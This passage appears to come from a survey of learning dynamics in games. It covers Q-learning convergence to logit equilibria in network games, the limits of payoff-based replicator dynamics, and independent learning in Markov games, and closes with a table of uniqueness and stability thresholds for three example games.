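Players may be able to reach a logit equilibrium without ever observing the opponent's actions. In Q-learning, each player keeps a score for every action, moves each score part of the way towards the action's current payoff, and plays the logit response to the scores. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which each pair of neighbours plays the same two-player game, and proves that a continuous-time version of Q-learning converges to a unique logit equilibrium if there is enough noise. For two players, its condition is that β times the norm of A + B′ is below 1. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* had already given a limit of 2, and the entropy calculation above extends this to 4, because below 4 the relative entropy between the equilibrium and current strategies falls along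 every path. Mixed Nash equilibria are harder to learn from payoffs alone. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) proves for a single population that a broad family of rules, which combine accumulated payoffs with a stable filter of past payoffs, cannot stabilise some isolated mixed Nash equilibria. A variant whose rest points need not be Nash equilibria can stabilise a logit equilibrium locally in any game with smoothly varying payoffs. Guarantees are weaker in Markov games, where the players' actions also affect which game they play next. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) gives an algorithm for players who learn only from their own feedback, but guarantees only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint play in which no player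 could gain by committing in advance to a different strategy.

### The limits in three games

The last two rows of the table refer to the equilibrium in which all actions are equally likely.

| | Matching pennies | Coordination game | Shapley's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction guarantees uniqueness | β < 1 | β < 2 | β < 2 |
| Monotonicity guarantees uniqueness | every β | β < 2 | β < 4 |
| Uniqueness actually fails | never | β > 2 | never |
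| Stable under smooth learning | every β | β ≤ 2 | β < 6 |
| Stable under full replacement | β < 1 | β < 2 | β < 3 |
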